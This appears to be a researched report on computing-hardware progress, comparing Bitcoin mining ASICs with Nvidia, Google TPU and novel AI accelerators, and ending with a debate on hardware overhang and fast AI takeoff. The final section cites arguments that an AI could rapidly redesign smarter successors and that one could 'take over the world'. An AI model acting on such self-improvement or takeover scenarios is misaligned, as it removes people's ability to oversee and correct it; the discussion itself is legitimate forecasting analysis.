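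The 38-day rate is believable for the first year but not for the second. Taylor reports that the first customer to receive an Avalon, the Bitcoin developer Jeff Garzik, earned about 15 coins on its first day. Miners as a group received about 3,600 a day, so his 66 billion hashes a second were about 0.4% of a network total near 16 trillion. One day's earnings are a rough guide, but if the network had doubled every 38 days for two years from that level, it would have reached nearly 10 million trillion hashes a second in early 2015. Magaki and colleagues give only 575,000 trillion for November 2015. Growth had slowed by June 2014, when the Ethereum Blog (2014) described the network as doubling every three months. If the 800-fold rise took place in the first year, the network then had to double about every four months to reach the November 2015 figure, which fits the blog's rate reasonably well.

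Better chips explain only part of this growth. A bitcoin was worth about $12 when Avalon took its first orders and peaked at $1,242 in November 2013, so miners could afford far more hardware and electricity. The network's computing power had grown even faster from mid-2010 to mid-2011, doubling every 33 days, while miners adopted graphics chips and the coin's price rose from cents to dollars. The total was still small then, so it could multiply quickly as people joined, whatever hardware they used.

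### Why old manufacturing processes were good enough

ASICMiner used a 130-nanometre process, Avalon a 110-nanometre one and the Radeon 7970 a 28-nanometre one. If these process names reflect actual feature sizes, the Radeon's process could fit about 20 times as many transistors into the same area as ASICMiner's. ASICMiner's chip still did 40 times as many hashes per joule as the Radeon, so the jump in computing density came with a large fall in transistor density.

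The difference came from what the transistors did. A processor has to fetch each instruction, decode it, find the numbers it refers to and store the result. It also has circuits for predicting and reordering instructions, which help with irregular programs but not with mining. Taylor estimates that a double hash takes a few thousand operations. A 3-gigahertz core that computes five million hashes a second, a good rate for a processor, takes 600 cycles for each one.

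Most mining ASICs don't execute instructions. The designer lays out a separate circuit for each round of SHA-256 in a row, with registers between them to hold intermediate results. On every cycle, a new nonce enters, the earlier ones each move forward a stage, and a finished hash comes out, so ASICMiner's chip could produce 330 million hashes a second at just 330 megahertz. FPGAs can use the same layout, but they build it from general-purpose blocks and are inefficient at the 32-bit additions that SHA-256 needs.

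These chips did not require a new kind of transistor, and manufacturers could have made them years earlier if anyone had had a reason to pay for them. The old processes suited small teams because putting a design into production cost little. ASICMiner raised about $160,000 by selling shares online. Butterfly Labs needed $500,000 for the masks of a 65-nanometre chip and took more than $250,000 in orders towards that sum on the first day.

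### Catching up with the newest process

Once the first ASICs proved profitable, better-funded companies moved to newer processes. BitFury had a 55-nanometre chip in mid-2013, Sweden's KnCMiner had a 28-nanometre chip by October, and mining chips reached 16 nanometres by mid-2015. Going from 130 to 16 nanometres would raise transistor density about 66-fold if features shrank as the names suggest. At Burg and Ausubel's later rate of one doubling every 33 months, that increase would take nearly 17 years. Mining chips made the move in two and a half years because the factories already existed and the designers only had to pay to use them.

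A new design could still beat a newer process for a while. BitFury's 55-nanometre chip used 0.8 joules per billion hashes, while several 28-nanometre rivals used more than 1.1. But better transistors soon accounted for nearly all the progress. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, separated the two effects with a model of what a chip's transistors could do, built from the data sheets of about 2,600 processors and graphics chips. They divided the actual improvement in mining chips by the improvement the model predicted from transistors alone:

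gain from design = total gain / gain from transistors = 510 / 307 ≈ 1.7

The 510-fold gain is the increase in hashes per second per square millimetre from the first ASICs to those of 2016. The transistor figure is an estimate, because makers of specialised chips often don't publish transistor counts, but even if it were far off, design would still account for only a small share of the gain. Design had brought a far larger gain in the earlier move to ASICs. In a longer series by Fuchs and Wentzlaff, hashing per square millimetre rose about 600,000-fold from an early AMD processor to the best ASIC and almost 600-fold from the first ASIC to the best, so the first ASIC was about 1,000 times as good as the processor by this measure.

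### The slowdown after 2016

By 2016 mining chips had caught up with the rest of the chip industry and could improve only as fast as the newest manufacturing process did. The table uses Song and Aste's list of the most efficient machines up to 2020 and, for the Antminer S23 Hydro, ABC Money's *ASIC Miner Trends In The UK* (2026).

| Period | Joules per trillion hashes | Growth in efficiency a year | Doubling time |
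|---|---|---|---|
| January 2013 – June 2016 | 9,351 to 98 | 280% | 6 months |
| June 2016 – March 2020 | 98 to 30 | 36% | 27 months |
| March 2020 – January 2026 | 30 to 9.5 | 22% | 42 months |

The S23 Hydro is water-cooled. Basing the last growth rate on the air-cooled version, which uses 11 joules, would lower it to 19%. Progress within these periods was uneven. The record fell only from 98 joules to 92 between June 2016 and February 2018, then dropped to 51 by May. *A Generalised Logical Layered Architecture for Blockchain Technology* (2021) also finds that the gains shrank between 2014 and 2020, and links them directly to the process each chip used.

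Song and Aste fit a single exponential to the years 2007 to 2020 and found that efficiency doubled every ten months on average. That average is accurate enough, but a forecaster who extended it from 2016 would have wrongly expected the S9's 98 joules per terahash to fall to about 0.03 by January 2026, roughly 1/300 of what the S23 Hydro achieved.

More efficient chips no longer guarantee a larger network. ChinaTechNews reports that total hashing fell from more than 1,000 million trillion hashes a second in late 2025 to about 870 million trillion in late July 2026, as mining became less profitable and companies switched their power supplies to AI. Asianet Newsable's *Bitcoin Mining Faces A Shakeout* cites an estimate by the investment firm CoinShares that a megawatt earns about $1.5 million a year in profit from AI work and $0.5 million from mining. The mining company Core Scientific paid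 $41.9 million to cancel an order of 3-nanometre mining chips, which CoinShares called the most efficient ever made.

### Why the gain was hard to repeat

Removing instruction handling from a chip gives a one-time gain. Fuchs and Wentzlaff found the same pattern at each change of hardware, where most of the gain from specialisation came with the new kind of chip and later designs added little. ASICBoost, a way of sharing work between hashes, was one of the few later improvements and saved about 20%. Designers have little else to try, because the steps of SHA-256 are fixed and there are only so many ways to lay them out in silicon.

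The fixed task also made the investment safer, because a mining ASIC can't do any other job and would be worthless if Bitcoin's hash function changed. In fields where programmers keep changing their methods, a chip hard-wired for one method may be obsolete before it has paid for itself, so designers have to keep some of the flexibility that mining chips lack.

Bitcoin's rules also kept the jump in hashing from becoming a jump in coins. The software targets one block every ten minutes, and after each 2,016 blocks it adjusts the difficulty according to how quickly those blocks were mined. If miners tripled their hashing overnight, blocks would arrive every 3.3 minutes, the next 2,016 would take less than five days instead of 14, and the difficulty would then triple. Miners would then be doing three times the work for the same number of coins.

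If hashing grows continuously, the difficulty is always slightly out of date, so blocks come a little early. With hashing doubling every 38 days, a batch takes about 11.4 days and coins appear 23% faster than planned. The extra 23% would disappear once growth stopped. An individual miner could still gain a lot by being early. Taylor calculates that at the average growth in difficulty up to 2017, a machine earned 57% of its lifetime coins in its first three months.

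## AI chips, 2012–2026

Mining chips made their jump because their task never changes. AI methods keep changing, but nearly all of them rely on multiplying matrices (rectangular tables of numbers), so chipmakers could build circuits for that operation without knowing what future programs would look like. By Nvidia's own count, the peak speed of its leading AI chip rose about 5,000-fold between 2012 and 2024. Smaller transistors account for only part of that increase, and much of the rest came from changes that engineers can make only a few times.

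### Why neural networks suit parallel chips

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, and adds up the products to make the next list. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and its million multiplications can all be done at the same time. If the network processes 1,000 examples together, the layer multiplies two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, which takes about two billion operations. Very little of this has to run in sequence, so the parallel speedup allowed by Amdahl's formula is large.

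Multiplying matrices also reduces the time a chip spends waiting for data. The two billion operations start from only two million numbers, so the chip can use each number a thousand times after fetching it. Fetching a number can take far more energy than multiplying it. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) gives the energy for multiplying two 32-bit numbers as 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in an older 45-nanometre process. Reading a number takes 5 picojoules from a small memory beside the circuit, 50 from a large memory on the same chip and 640 from a separate memory chip. Bill Dally is Nvidia's chief scientist, and much of the public account of these chips comes from his talks.

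When a language model writes for a single user, it produces one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read every weight from memory and use it only once. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of 4 bits each, or 35 gigabytes. Nvidia's B200 chip can read 8,000 gigabytes a second from its memory (NVIDIA, 2024), enough for about 230 tokens a second. Its arithmetic circuits are fast enough for about 70,000, so speeding up the arithmetic alone would give the user almost no improvement. Operators narrow the gap by serving many users together, so that the chip uses each weight more than once per read.

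### Graphics chips and the first TPU

Graphics chips already had many small cores, because a screen has many pixels to colour at once. In 2009 Raina, Madhavan and Ng reported in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* that a graphics chip trained their networks up to 70 times as fast as a dual-core processor. One training run fell from several weeks to about a day.

The baseline probably exaggerated the graphics chip's advantage. A year later, for *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, Lee, Kim and colleagues at Intel carefully tuned 14 parallel programs for both kinds of chip. The graphics chip was only 2.5 times as fast on average. Intel sold the CPUs, which did better in this comparison than in earlier ones, and the programs were not neural networks. Still, the result suggests that some of the early speed-ups came from comparing well-tuned code with ordinary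 code.

AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, was trained on two Nvidia graphics chips. Dally (2026), in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, says training took about two weeks, although the AlexNet paper gives five to six days. He argues that the algorithms dated from the 1980s and the large datasets from the late 2000s, so computing power was what had been missing. Nvidia has an interest in that account, but the cards were already on sale, as they were for Bitcoin's first graphics-chip miners, so this was another hardware overhang.

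Google went further and built an accelerator only for running trained networks. The first version of this Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) entered service in 2015. It has a grid of 65,536 multipliers for 8-bit numbers, and data pass from one multiplier to the next without going back to memory. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) compared it with an Intel Haswell server processor and Nvidia's K80 graphics chip on six networks that represented 95% of the neural-network work in Google's data centres. The TPU was about 15 to 30 times as fast as the other two and did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt.

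The result is unusually useful because these were real workloads, but the comparison favoured the TPU. The TPU worked with 8-bit numbers, while the K80 had no fast circuits for them. Some tests also required an answer within a few milliseconds, which kept the other chips from processing large batches. The K80 came out about a year earlier, so a 15-fold gain over it puts the TPU roughly five years ahead of Nordhaus's trend of 55% a year. That lead is about the same as that of the first mining ASICs and well below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

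### Where a 5,000-fold gain came from

Nvidia kept its chips programmable and added specialized circuits one generation at a time. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) compares the K20X of 2012, which peaked at 3.94 trillion operations a second, with the B200 of 2024, which peaks at 20,000 trillion. Dally divides the gain into five factors, which multiply to 4,800.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings | Room left |
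|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller number formats, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 | 5 | Two more halvings reach a single bit |
| Matrix instructions | 12.5 | 3.6 | About 1.1-fold |
| Manufacturing process, 28 to 4 nm | 3 | 1.6 | Continues slowly |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 1 | Depends on how many weights a network can lose |
| Two chips joined as one | 2 | 1 | More chips, at more cost |

Number formats made the largest difference. A multiplier has to combine every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so halving the number of bits cuts the work to about a quarter. In Dally's 2023 energy figures, multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers takes about 16 times as much energy as multiplying two 8-bit ones. Moving a number only gets cheaper in proportion to its bits. Dally's slides credit the step from 32 bits to 8 with a 16-fold gain and the step from 8 to 4 with another twofold. (In the 2026 lecture he says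 the last step gave almost fourfold, which would make the total too large.)

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so most of the recent work has gone into choosing those values well. Nvidia's format, NVFP4, gives every group of 16 numbers its own 8-bit scale factor. This adds half a bit per number but lets the 16 values fit each group's range. The software also clips the few extreme weights to a smaller magnitude. That makes the extremes less accurate but packs the available values more closely around zero, where most weights lie. Dally says clipping makes four bits almost as accurate as six.

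Chipmakers can't repeat the move from 32 bits to 4, which took three halvings, because two more would leave one bit per number. Dally thinks future chips can go well below four bits, and notes that data compression can store some symbols in less than one bit on average. But each halving loses more information than the last, and the techniques that restore accuracy take extra circuits and time.

Nvidia's matrix instructions save energy differently, by spreading the overhead of each instruction over more operations. By Dally's figures, a chip spends about 30 picojoules fetching and decoding an instruction and collecting its numbers, whether the instruction does two operations or 128. Mining ASICs had removed this overhead by doing without instructions.

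| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic (picojoules) | Overhead as a share of the total | Total per operation (picojoules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiplication and addition | 2 | 1.5 | 95% | 15.8 |
| Four multiplications and additions | 8 | 6 | 83% | 4.5 |
| Product of two 4 × 4 matrices | 128 | 110 | 21% | 1.1 |

Nvidia introduced the matrix instruction in 2017 with the V100, in circuits it markets as Tensor Cores. The instruction cut the energy per operation to about a fourteenth of what a single multiplication and addition had needed. In the lecture, Dally puts the energy overhead of current chips at about 11%. Removing all of it would allow only about 12% more arithmetic for the same energy, so this source of improvement is almost used up.

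Skipping zeros has a stricter condition, because the zeros must fit a pattern. Many weights in a trained network are close to zero, and the programmer can set them to zero and train the rest a little longer to make up for the loss. Nvidia's chips since the A100 of 2020 can skip zeros when at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The chip stores the other two along with their positions and does half the multiplications. If a network doesn't fit the pattern, the B200's top speed falls from 20,000 trillion operations per second to 10,000 trillion.

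The last factor of two came from using two chips, not from a gain in density by area. Each chip in a B200 is about as large as lithography machines can print, and a fast connection joins the two. Dally told his audience that Nvidia had "kind of cheated a little bit". Power also rose, and Dally puts the gain in energy efficiency at 1,250-fold, a quarter of the gain in speed.

Dally's threefold gain from manufacturing counts only the improvement in performance per watt. The spacing of the wires shrank by slightly less than a factor of three between the 28- and 4-nanometre processes, although their names suggest a factor of seven. Manufacturing contributed more by transistor count, which rose from about 7 billion in the K20X to 208 billion in the B200. Part of that increase came from putting two chips in one package, but most came from higher density. Denser chips had room for the new matrix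 circuits, and without them several of the other gains would have been much smaller.

### Whether single generations stand out

In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected specifications for 102 Nvidia datacentre chips released between 2007 and 2025, including lesser-known ones, and fitted an exponential to each measure.

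| Measure | Growth a year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed with 16-bit numbers | 62% | 1.4 |
| Speed with 32-bit numbers | 51% | 1.7 |
| Speed with 64-bit numbers, on chips with many 64-bit circuits | 40% | 2.1 |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.3 |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 |
| Launch price | 15% | 5.0 |
| Power | 5% | 15 |

The study excludes 8-bit and 4-bit formats, and the speeds in the table exclude the gain from skipping zeros. Its growth rates are therefore much lower than that of "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, which claims a 1,000-fold gain in the eight years to 2024, or 138% a year. That claim compares 16-bit operations on the P100 of 2016 with 4-bit operations on the B200, and counts the skipped zeros on the B200. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that nobody can keep reducing the number of bits, so the rate is a poor guide to the future.

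The study's own figure of 62% a year also partly reflects a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit speeds, because chips from before 2016 had no 16-bit circuits and the study uses their 32-bit speed instead. Epoch AI's earlier work, which covers more kinds of chip and treats matrix circuits separately, found that 16-bit speed grew only 36% a year. All of these figures are based on theoretical peak speeds, which real programs seldom reach.

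Each step can be measured using the chips that Dally charts. The table uses the 62% rate. "Same format" means the same number of bits and the same treatment of zeros. The A100 specifications come from a 2022 Nvidia slide deck on an ACM website.

| Step | Advertised gain | Gain in the same format | Years between | Years ahead, as advertised | Years ahead, same format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 to V100 (2017) | 5.9-fold | 5.9-fold | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
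| V100 to A100 (2020) | 10-fold | 2.5-fold | 3 | 1.8 | 1.1 behind |
| A100 to H100 (2022) | 3.2-fold | 3.2-fold | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| H100 to B200 (2024) | 5-fold | 2.5-fold | 2 | 1.3 | 0.1 behind |

The V100 stands out because of its matrix instruction. It was 2.7 years ahead of the trend, or 3.2 years if the rate of progress is calculated only from Nvidia's chips up to 2016. Both figures are far below ten years. The gain was confined to matrix arithmetic with 16-bit inputs. On ordinary 32-bit work, the V100 was only about 1.5 times as fast as the P100.

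The B200's fivefold gain over the H100 is almost as large, but a factor of four comes from using half as many bits per number and two chips instead of one. In the same number format, each chip is only 1.25 times as fast as an H100, which came out two years earlier.

Memory bandwidth had a bigger jump by this measure, although it attracted less attention. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks memory chips and places them next to the processor, where thousands of short wires can carry data at once. Nvidia began using it in 2016, and the best bandwidth rose from 333 to 732 gigabytes a second in one generation. That 2.2-fold gain put bandwidth about four years ahead of its overall trend, and six to seven years ahead of the slower trend for the older type of memory. The gain did little for price-performance because chips with HBM cost more. Bandwidth per dollar rose only about 8% a year over the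 whole period.

Nvidia's newer chips are slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific programs need. Its speed on such work peaked with the H100 in 2022, and its B300 of 2025 has very few circuits for it. AMD's best chip of 2025 is 63 times as fast as the B300 on this work. Chip design can also give a company a large lead, but competitors can copy the idea. In 16-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's V100 was five times as fast as AMD's chip of 2017, but AMD added its own matrix circuits in 2020 and was 12% ahead by 2025.

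### What a dollar buys

Higher prices have offset part of the gain. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit speed grew 62% a year, while 16-bit speed per dollar, unadjusted for inflation, grew 41%. They found launch prices for only two-thirds of the chips, because large customers negotiate in private.

Epoch AI's series, which rose about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 after inflation, measures performance in bit-operations, meaning operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each. A chip that does twice as many operations at half the width scores the same, so a smaller format doesn't raise the score by itself. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but is about 200 times as fast by this measure, so it is about 37 times as cost-effective. That is also a gain of 49% a year over nine years.

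This is much faster than forecasters could have expected from earlier graphics cards. At the pace AI Impacts found for 32-bit numbers up to 2017, tenfold every 10 to 16 years, a 37-fold gain would take 16 to 25 years. The GB300 is therefore 7 to 16 years ahead of the old trend, though the two measures differ and AI Impacts looked mostly at consumer cards. The lead built up over several generations rather than in a single one, as one would expect from a change of pace.

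Performance per dollar in Epoch AI's series grew unevenly. It rose only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, while customers were still mostly buying the H100, and then roughly doubled in a year as they moved to the Blackwell generation. But the GB200, the first Blackwell chip in the series, offered only 2.1 times as much performance per dollar in late 2024 as the H100 had in early 2023. At 49% a year, that gain would have taken about two months longer. The rapid rise in the average for purchased chips mostly reflects how quickly customers switched.

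Profit margins made a bigger difference to performance per dollar than any new generation of chips. In late 2024, Google's TPU v6e provided about six times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100, according to Epoch AI's figures. But Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and the H100 at what Nvidia's customers pay, which includes Nvidia's large margin. An outside customer would not have got a TPU at Google's price.

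### Advertised and measured gains from whole racks

Large models don't fit on one chip, so Nvidia now sells entire racks as a unit. The GB200 NVL72 connects 72 Blackwell chips with cables short enough to carry signals at 200 billion bits a second. Each chip does arithmetic at the same speed as in a smaller server, but the chips spend less time waiting for each other when they share a model.

In his 2024 slides, Dally claimed that Blackwell had 4 times the training speed, 30 times the inference speed (the speed of running a trained model) and 25 times the energy efficiency of the previous generation. The closest thing to an independent check is MLPerf, a set of benchmarks that companies run on their own machines under common rules, with results that competitors can inspect. In the inference round of April 2025, Nvidia's rack was about 30 times as fast as a server with eight H200 chips on Llama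 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta. But the rack has nine times as many chips, so each chip was a little over three times as fast. In the training round that June, Blackwell was 2.2 times as fast as the previous generation on the same model, with equal numbers of chips.

The 30-fold claim at the launch was per chip, but it applied to a very large model that had to respond quickly. Dally's lecture shows why the required speed matters. An operator can get more tokens from each chip by grouping many users together, but each user then waits longer. If the old system can barely respond at the required speed, its output at that speed is close to zero, and almost any new system will beat it by a large factor. The gain is much smaller when users can wait.

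Software also complicates the comparison. Dally's 2023 slides show the H100 training up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 did in its first MLPerf round. By then, better software had made the A100 itself up to 2.5 times as fast. If both maximums come from the same test, the new chip accounts for a factor of about 2.7, slightly less than the 3.2 expected from its specifications. Tests right after a launch can instead understate a new chip's gain, because its software is not ready. Dally says the H100 became 2.5 to 3 times as fast on MLPerf in six months with no change to the hardware.

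Nvidia advertises a peak of 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second for inference, and 35,000 trillion for training, for Rubin, the 2026 chip in its Vera Rubin racks. The inference figure is five times the B200's peak without skipped zeros. Rubin has 336 billion transistors, 1.6 times as many as the B200. The inference figure would put Rubin 1.3 years ahead of a trend of 62% growth a year, and the training figure would put it about half a year ahead. Nvidia also promises to cut the cost of a token by up to a factor of ten, though the reduction depends on the model and the response time.

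Google advertises that Ironwood, its seventh TPU generation, has ten times the peak speed of its TPU v5p. Ironwood went on general sale in late 2025. Google's figure compares 8-bit operations on Ironwood with 16-bit operations on the v5p. With 8-bit numbers on both, the gain is fivefold in about two years, the same as Rubin's.

### Designs that promise tenfold gains

Several companies argue that a different kind of chip could still produce a leap. Most of their designs are meant to move data more efficiently, since that is where ordinary chips waste the most time.

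Manufacturers normally cut a silicon wafer into dozens of chips. Cerebras, an American company, leaves it whole and spreads 44 gigabytes of memory among the processing cores, so data travel only a very short distance. The company reports a memory bandwidth of 21,000 trillion bytes a second, more than 2,000 times that of a B200. The gain for users is far smaller. In May 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured 2,522 tokens a second for one user on Llama 4 Maverick, another Meta model, compared with 1,038 on a server with eight Blackwell chips. This 2.4-fold difference is in response speed and does not measure tokens per dollar. The main restriction is memory, since Maverick's 400 billion weights would fill more than nine wafers at one byte each.

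Taalas, a Canadian start-up, builds a model's weights into the chip's circuits, so the chip never has to fetch them. In February 2026 it reported about 17,000 tokens a second for one user on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with eight billion weights. By comparison, a B200 could read such a model's weights from memory about 2,000 times a second at 4 bits each. This may be a real eight- or ninefold leap in response speed, although the 17,000 figure is the company's own and the chip uses very small number formats that reduce its accuracy somewhat. Apart from small adjustments, the chip can run only that model, so running a better one requires a new chip.

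Dally illustrates the risk of hard-wiring with DeepSeek-V3, which used a new method of attention (the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones). A chip built around the older method could not have run it well. A model-specific chip makes most sense for a company that expects to run the same model in very large volumes for a year or more.

Another possibility is to stack memory directly on top of the logic. In slides from Stanford, the computer architect John Hennessy lists the obstacles as cooling, the density of connections between layers, and the share of chips that work. He adds that HBM, which already stacks memory, improves bandwidth but not the delay before the first data arrive. In December 2025 a team from Stanford and three other universities reported that a prototype with memory and logic in the same stack was about four times as fast as a comparable flat chip.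 The comparison was not with a B200, because the prototype used an old manufacturing process. The team projected gains of up to twelvefold from simulations of taller stacks.

Energy use limits what stacking can do. In an experimental Nvidia accelerator that Dally describes, arithmetic used about 47% of the energy, and on-chip memory and data movement used the rest. If the memory and data movement used no energy, the chip would do only about twice as much work per joule. Stacking could help more when a chip spends most of its time reading weights from separate memory chips, as it does when serving a single user.

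Optical chips multiply numbers by changing the brightness of light, and analogue electronic chips do it by passing current through adjustable resistances. Both can carry out many multiplications at once with little energy, but converting the results back to digital numbers uses energy and limits precision. *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (2025), a paper from the company Lightmatter, reported an optical processor that did 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 80 watts. That is 0.8 trillion operations a second per watt, almost exactly the specified efficiency of Nvidia's A100 from 2020. The processor ran standard neural networks accurately, which is an achievement for an optical chip, but it hasn't produced a jump in energy efficiency.

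The best-known analogue result comes from a 2023 IBM chip, which reached up to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt on speech recognition. A tiny digital test chip from Nvidia's researchers reached 95.6 trillion with 4-bit numbers, half of them zeros. Neither figure covers a complete system, but they give little reason to think that analogue arithmetic is far ahead of digital.

### Whether the large gains are spent

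Tim Dettmers, who developed widely used methods for running models with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that graphics chips stopped improving in any lasting way around 2018. He says chipmakers have since added features that can each improve performance only once, such as matrix circuits, high-bandwidth memory, and 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. He expects any smaller number format to bring a trade-off between speed and memory, and he thinks improvements to whole racks will run out in 2026 or 2027.

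Nvidia's own breakdown supports much of this. If engineers could halve the number of bits again, skip three of every four weights instead of two, and remove all the remaining instruction overhead, the combined gain would be about 4.5-fold. At 62% a year, that is only three years of progress. Del Sozzo and colleagues, who do not sell chips, also doubt that the trend will continue at its past rate, because many of the improvements were short-term solutions.

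Buyers have gained more than smaller number formats since 2018, so Dettmers goes too far if he means that those were the only gain. Epoch AI's measure doesn't count a smaller format as a gain in itself, and it still rose 49% a year. Rubin's advertised fivefold gain also comes without a move to fewer bits. Each feature on Dettmers's list looked like a one-off when it arrived, but another followed. The same was true of vacuum tubes and transistors, although past successors don't guarantee another.

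The chip makers expect more such successors. In his 2024 slides, Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, predicts another tenfold gain from better number formats, more zeros and less data movement, and a further 10- to 100-fold from more efficient models, a software improvement. Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law* reports that he was confident in 2023 that the trend would continue. But in 2026 he told his audience that "some of the easy things have been mined", and said he hoped Nvidia could keep doubling performance with each generation. With a new generation every two years, performance would grow 41% a year, or 32-fold in a decade, compared with about 127-fold at the 62% annual rate that Nvidia's chips have kept since 2007.

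## What a hardware jump would do to AI capability

No single generation of AI chips has put performance ten years ahead of its trend, but a new design still could. If computing suddenly became ten times, or even a thousand times, cheaper, AI developers could train larger models, run more copies of existing models, or immediately scale up a new method. At recent growth rates, a tenfold gain would bring forward less than a year of progress, rather than the sudden leap in capability some writers expect, because developers already increase their computing and improve their algorithms so quickly.

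### The argument for a sudden leap

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post on the relevant chapter, gives his formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Bostrom thinks hardware may have low recalcitrance, his term for how hard a system is to improve, because a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines. Optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving a system, would also rise once an AI reached human level, first because success attracts investors and later because the AI could do much of the work itself. He concludes that the step from human level to far beyond it would probably take between minutes and years, though he doesn't rule out decades.

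How fast AI capability rises depends partly on how much hardware is available when the software arrives. According to AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, if the software comes before the hardware is cheap, the first powerful AI systems will be expensive and rare. If cheap hardware comes first, one powerful system could become many almost at once, a situation called a hardware overhang. The longer the software takes, the larger the overhang can grow. Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman therefore argued that an early breakthrough would be slower and more predictable than a late one, as Sandberg reports in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

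Even the hardware that trained a model could run a very large number of copies of it. Training a language model takes about six operations per weight for each token, while running it takes about two. A cluster that trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days could therefore produce about five million tokens a second running the finished model. If each copy writes ten tokens a second, that is about 500,000 copies. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) puts the number in the millions for a model as capable as a human. Both figures are generous, because chips usually do fewer useful operations a second when writing text than when training.

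Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the 2000s, argues that more hardware could let developers run a larger and faster AI, as well as more copies of it. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is a written exchange about an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expects more gradual change. In it, Yudkowsky imagines that somebody assembles the parts of a general intelligence and it works. The developers could then make it 100 times as large by using 100 times as many graphics chips, and run some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast. It would then have more thinking power than people had put into designing it, so it could design a smarter successor.

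### Why others expect gradual change

The most direct objection is that developers would already be using the hardware. AI Impacts argues that if extra computing is cheap and brings unusually large gains, it would be surprising if developers didn't use it until AI was nearly at human level. Readers make the same objection in the comments on *Superintelligence 6*. One reply there is that a new method may not work at all until it suddenly does, so nobody could have used the extra hardware earlier. That is possible, but then the method caused the leap, and its sudden appearance would still need an explanation.

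AI Impacts has a similar answer to the argument about copies. Anyone can copy a new audio player onto millions of computers, but those computers already have a slightly worse one, so the world's supply of music doesn't suddenly grow. Human-level software released today would spread quickly and have a huge effect, but only because it would be so far ahead of existing software. On this view, a hardware overhang can enlarge a jump that has another cause, but can't cause one on its own.

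This seems right for ordinary progress in hardware. But AI Impacts makes an exception for when the opportunity to use more hardware appears suddenly, as it would if prices fell overnight. Hadshar and Lintz, in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, also say that advances in computing technology could suddenly raise the supply of computing power. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) A sudden increase in capital could have the same effect, and a moratorium on large training runs would let unused capacity, or overhang, build up. They think the overhang may be smaller now than it will be later.

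Part of the disagreement comes from the word "overhang". *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a forum post, separates an overhang before AGI from one after it. In the first, researchers find a good enough algorithm while much larger training runs are still affordable. In the second, there is enough hardware to run many copies of the AGI. AI developers now spend so much on training that the overhang before AGI may be small, but devrandom's arithmetic suggests that the one after it would be large.

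Christiano argues that if a developer can raise a sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it would have been worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that could merely transform it. He therefore expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky replies that an earlier version with 95% of the technology may have far less than 95% of the effect. He knows of no currency that, a year before Bitcoin, used nearly all of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. Chimpanzees have most of the biological machinery of the human brain but have built nothing like a nuclear plant.

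Christiano answers that engineers will try to make AI as useful as they can at every stage, whereas evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness. Yudkowsky grants that this changes the path, but says a fairly small genetic change still gave humans the ability to make everything from flint axes to spacecraft, so such steps must be possible. His examples show that a leap can happen, which Christiano doesn't need to deny. But Yudkowsky chose them because they were abrupt, so they can't be used to estimate how often leaps happen.

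A threshold can turn steady progress into a jump. Grace points out that an intercontinental missile flies unpowered for most of its journey, so it needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far faster than any aeroplane at the time. Anyone who had followed the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump. AI Impacts replies that people will pay to reach a valuable threshold early. If a gun were a hundred times as useful above a certain bullet speed, its makers would spend up to almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Speed would then jump without a jump in the value buyers got per dollar. This argument is theoretical, and AI Impacts doesn't know how well history supports it.

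Yudkowsky worries most about a threshold in feedback. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons produces the next. After 10,000 generations, a reaction with a multiplication factor of 0.999 falls to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting level, while one with a factor of 1.001 grows about 22,000-fold. AI that improves AI might behave the same way, and a hardware gain could push it past the threshold.

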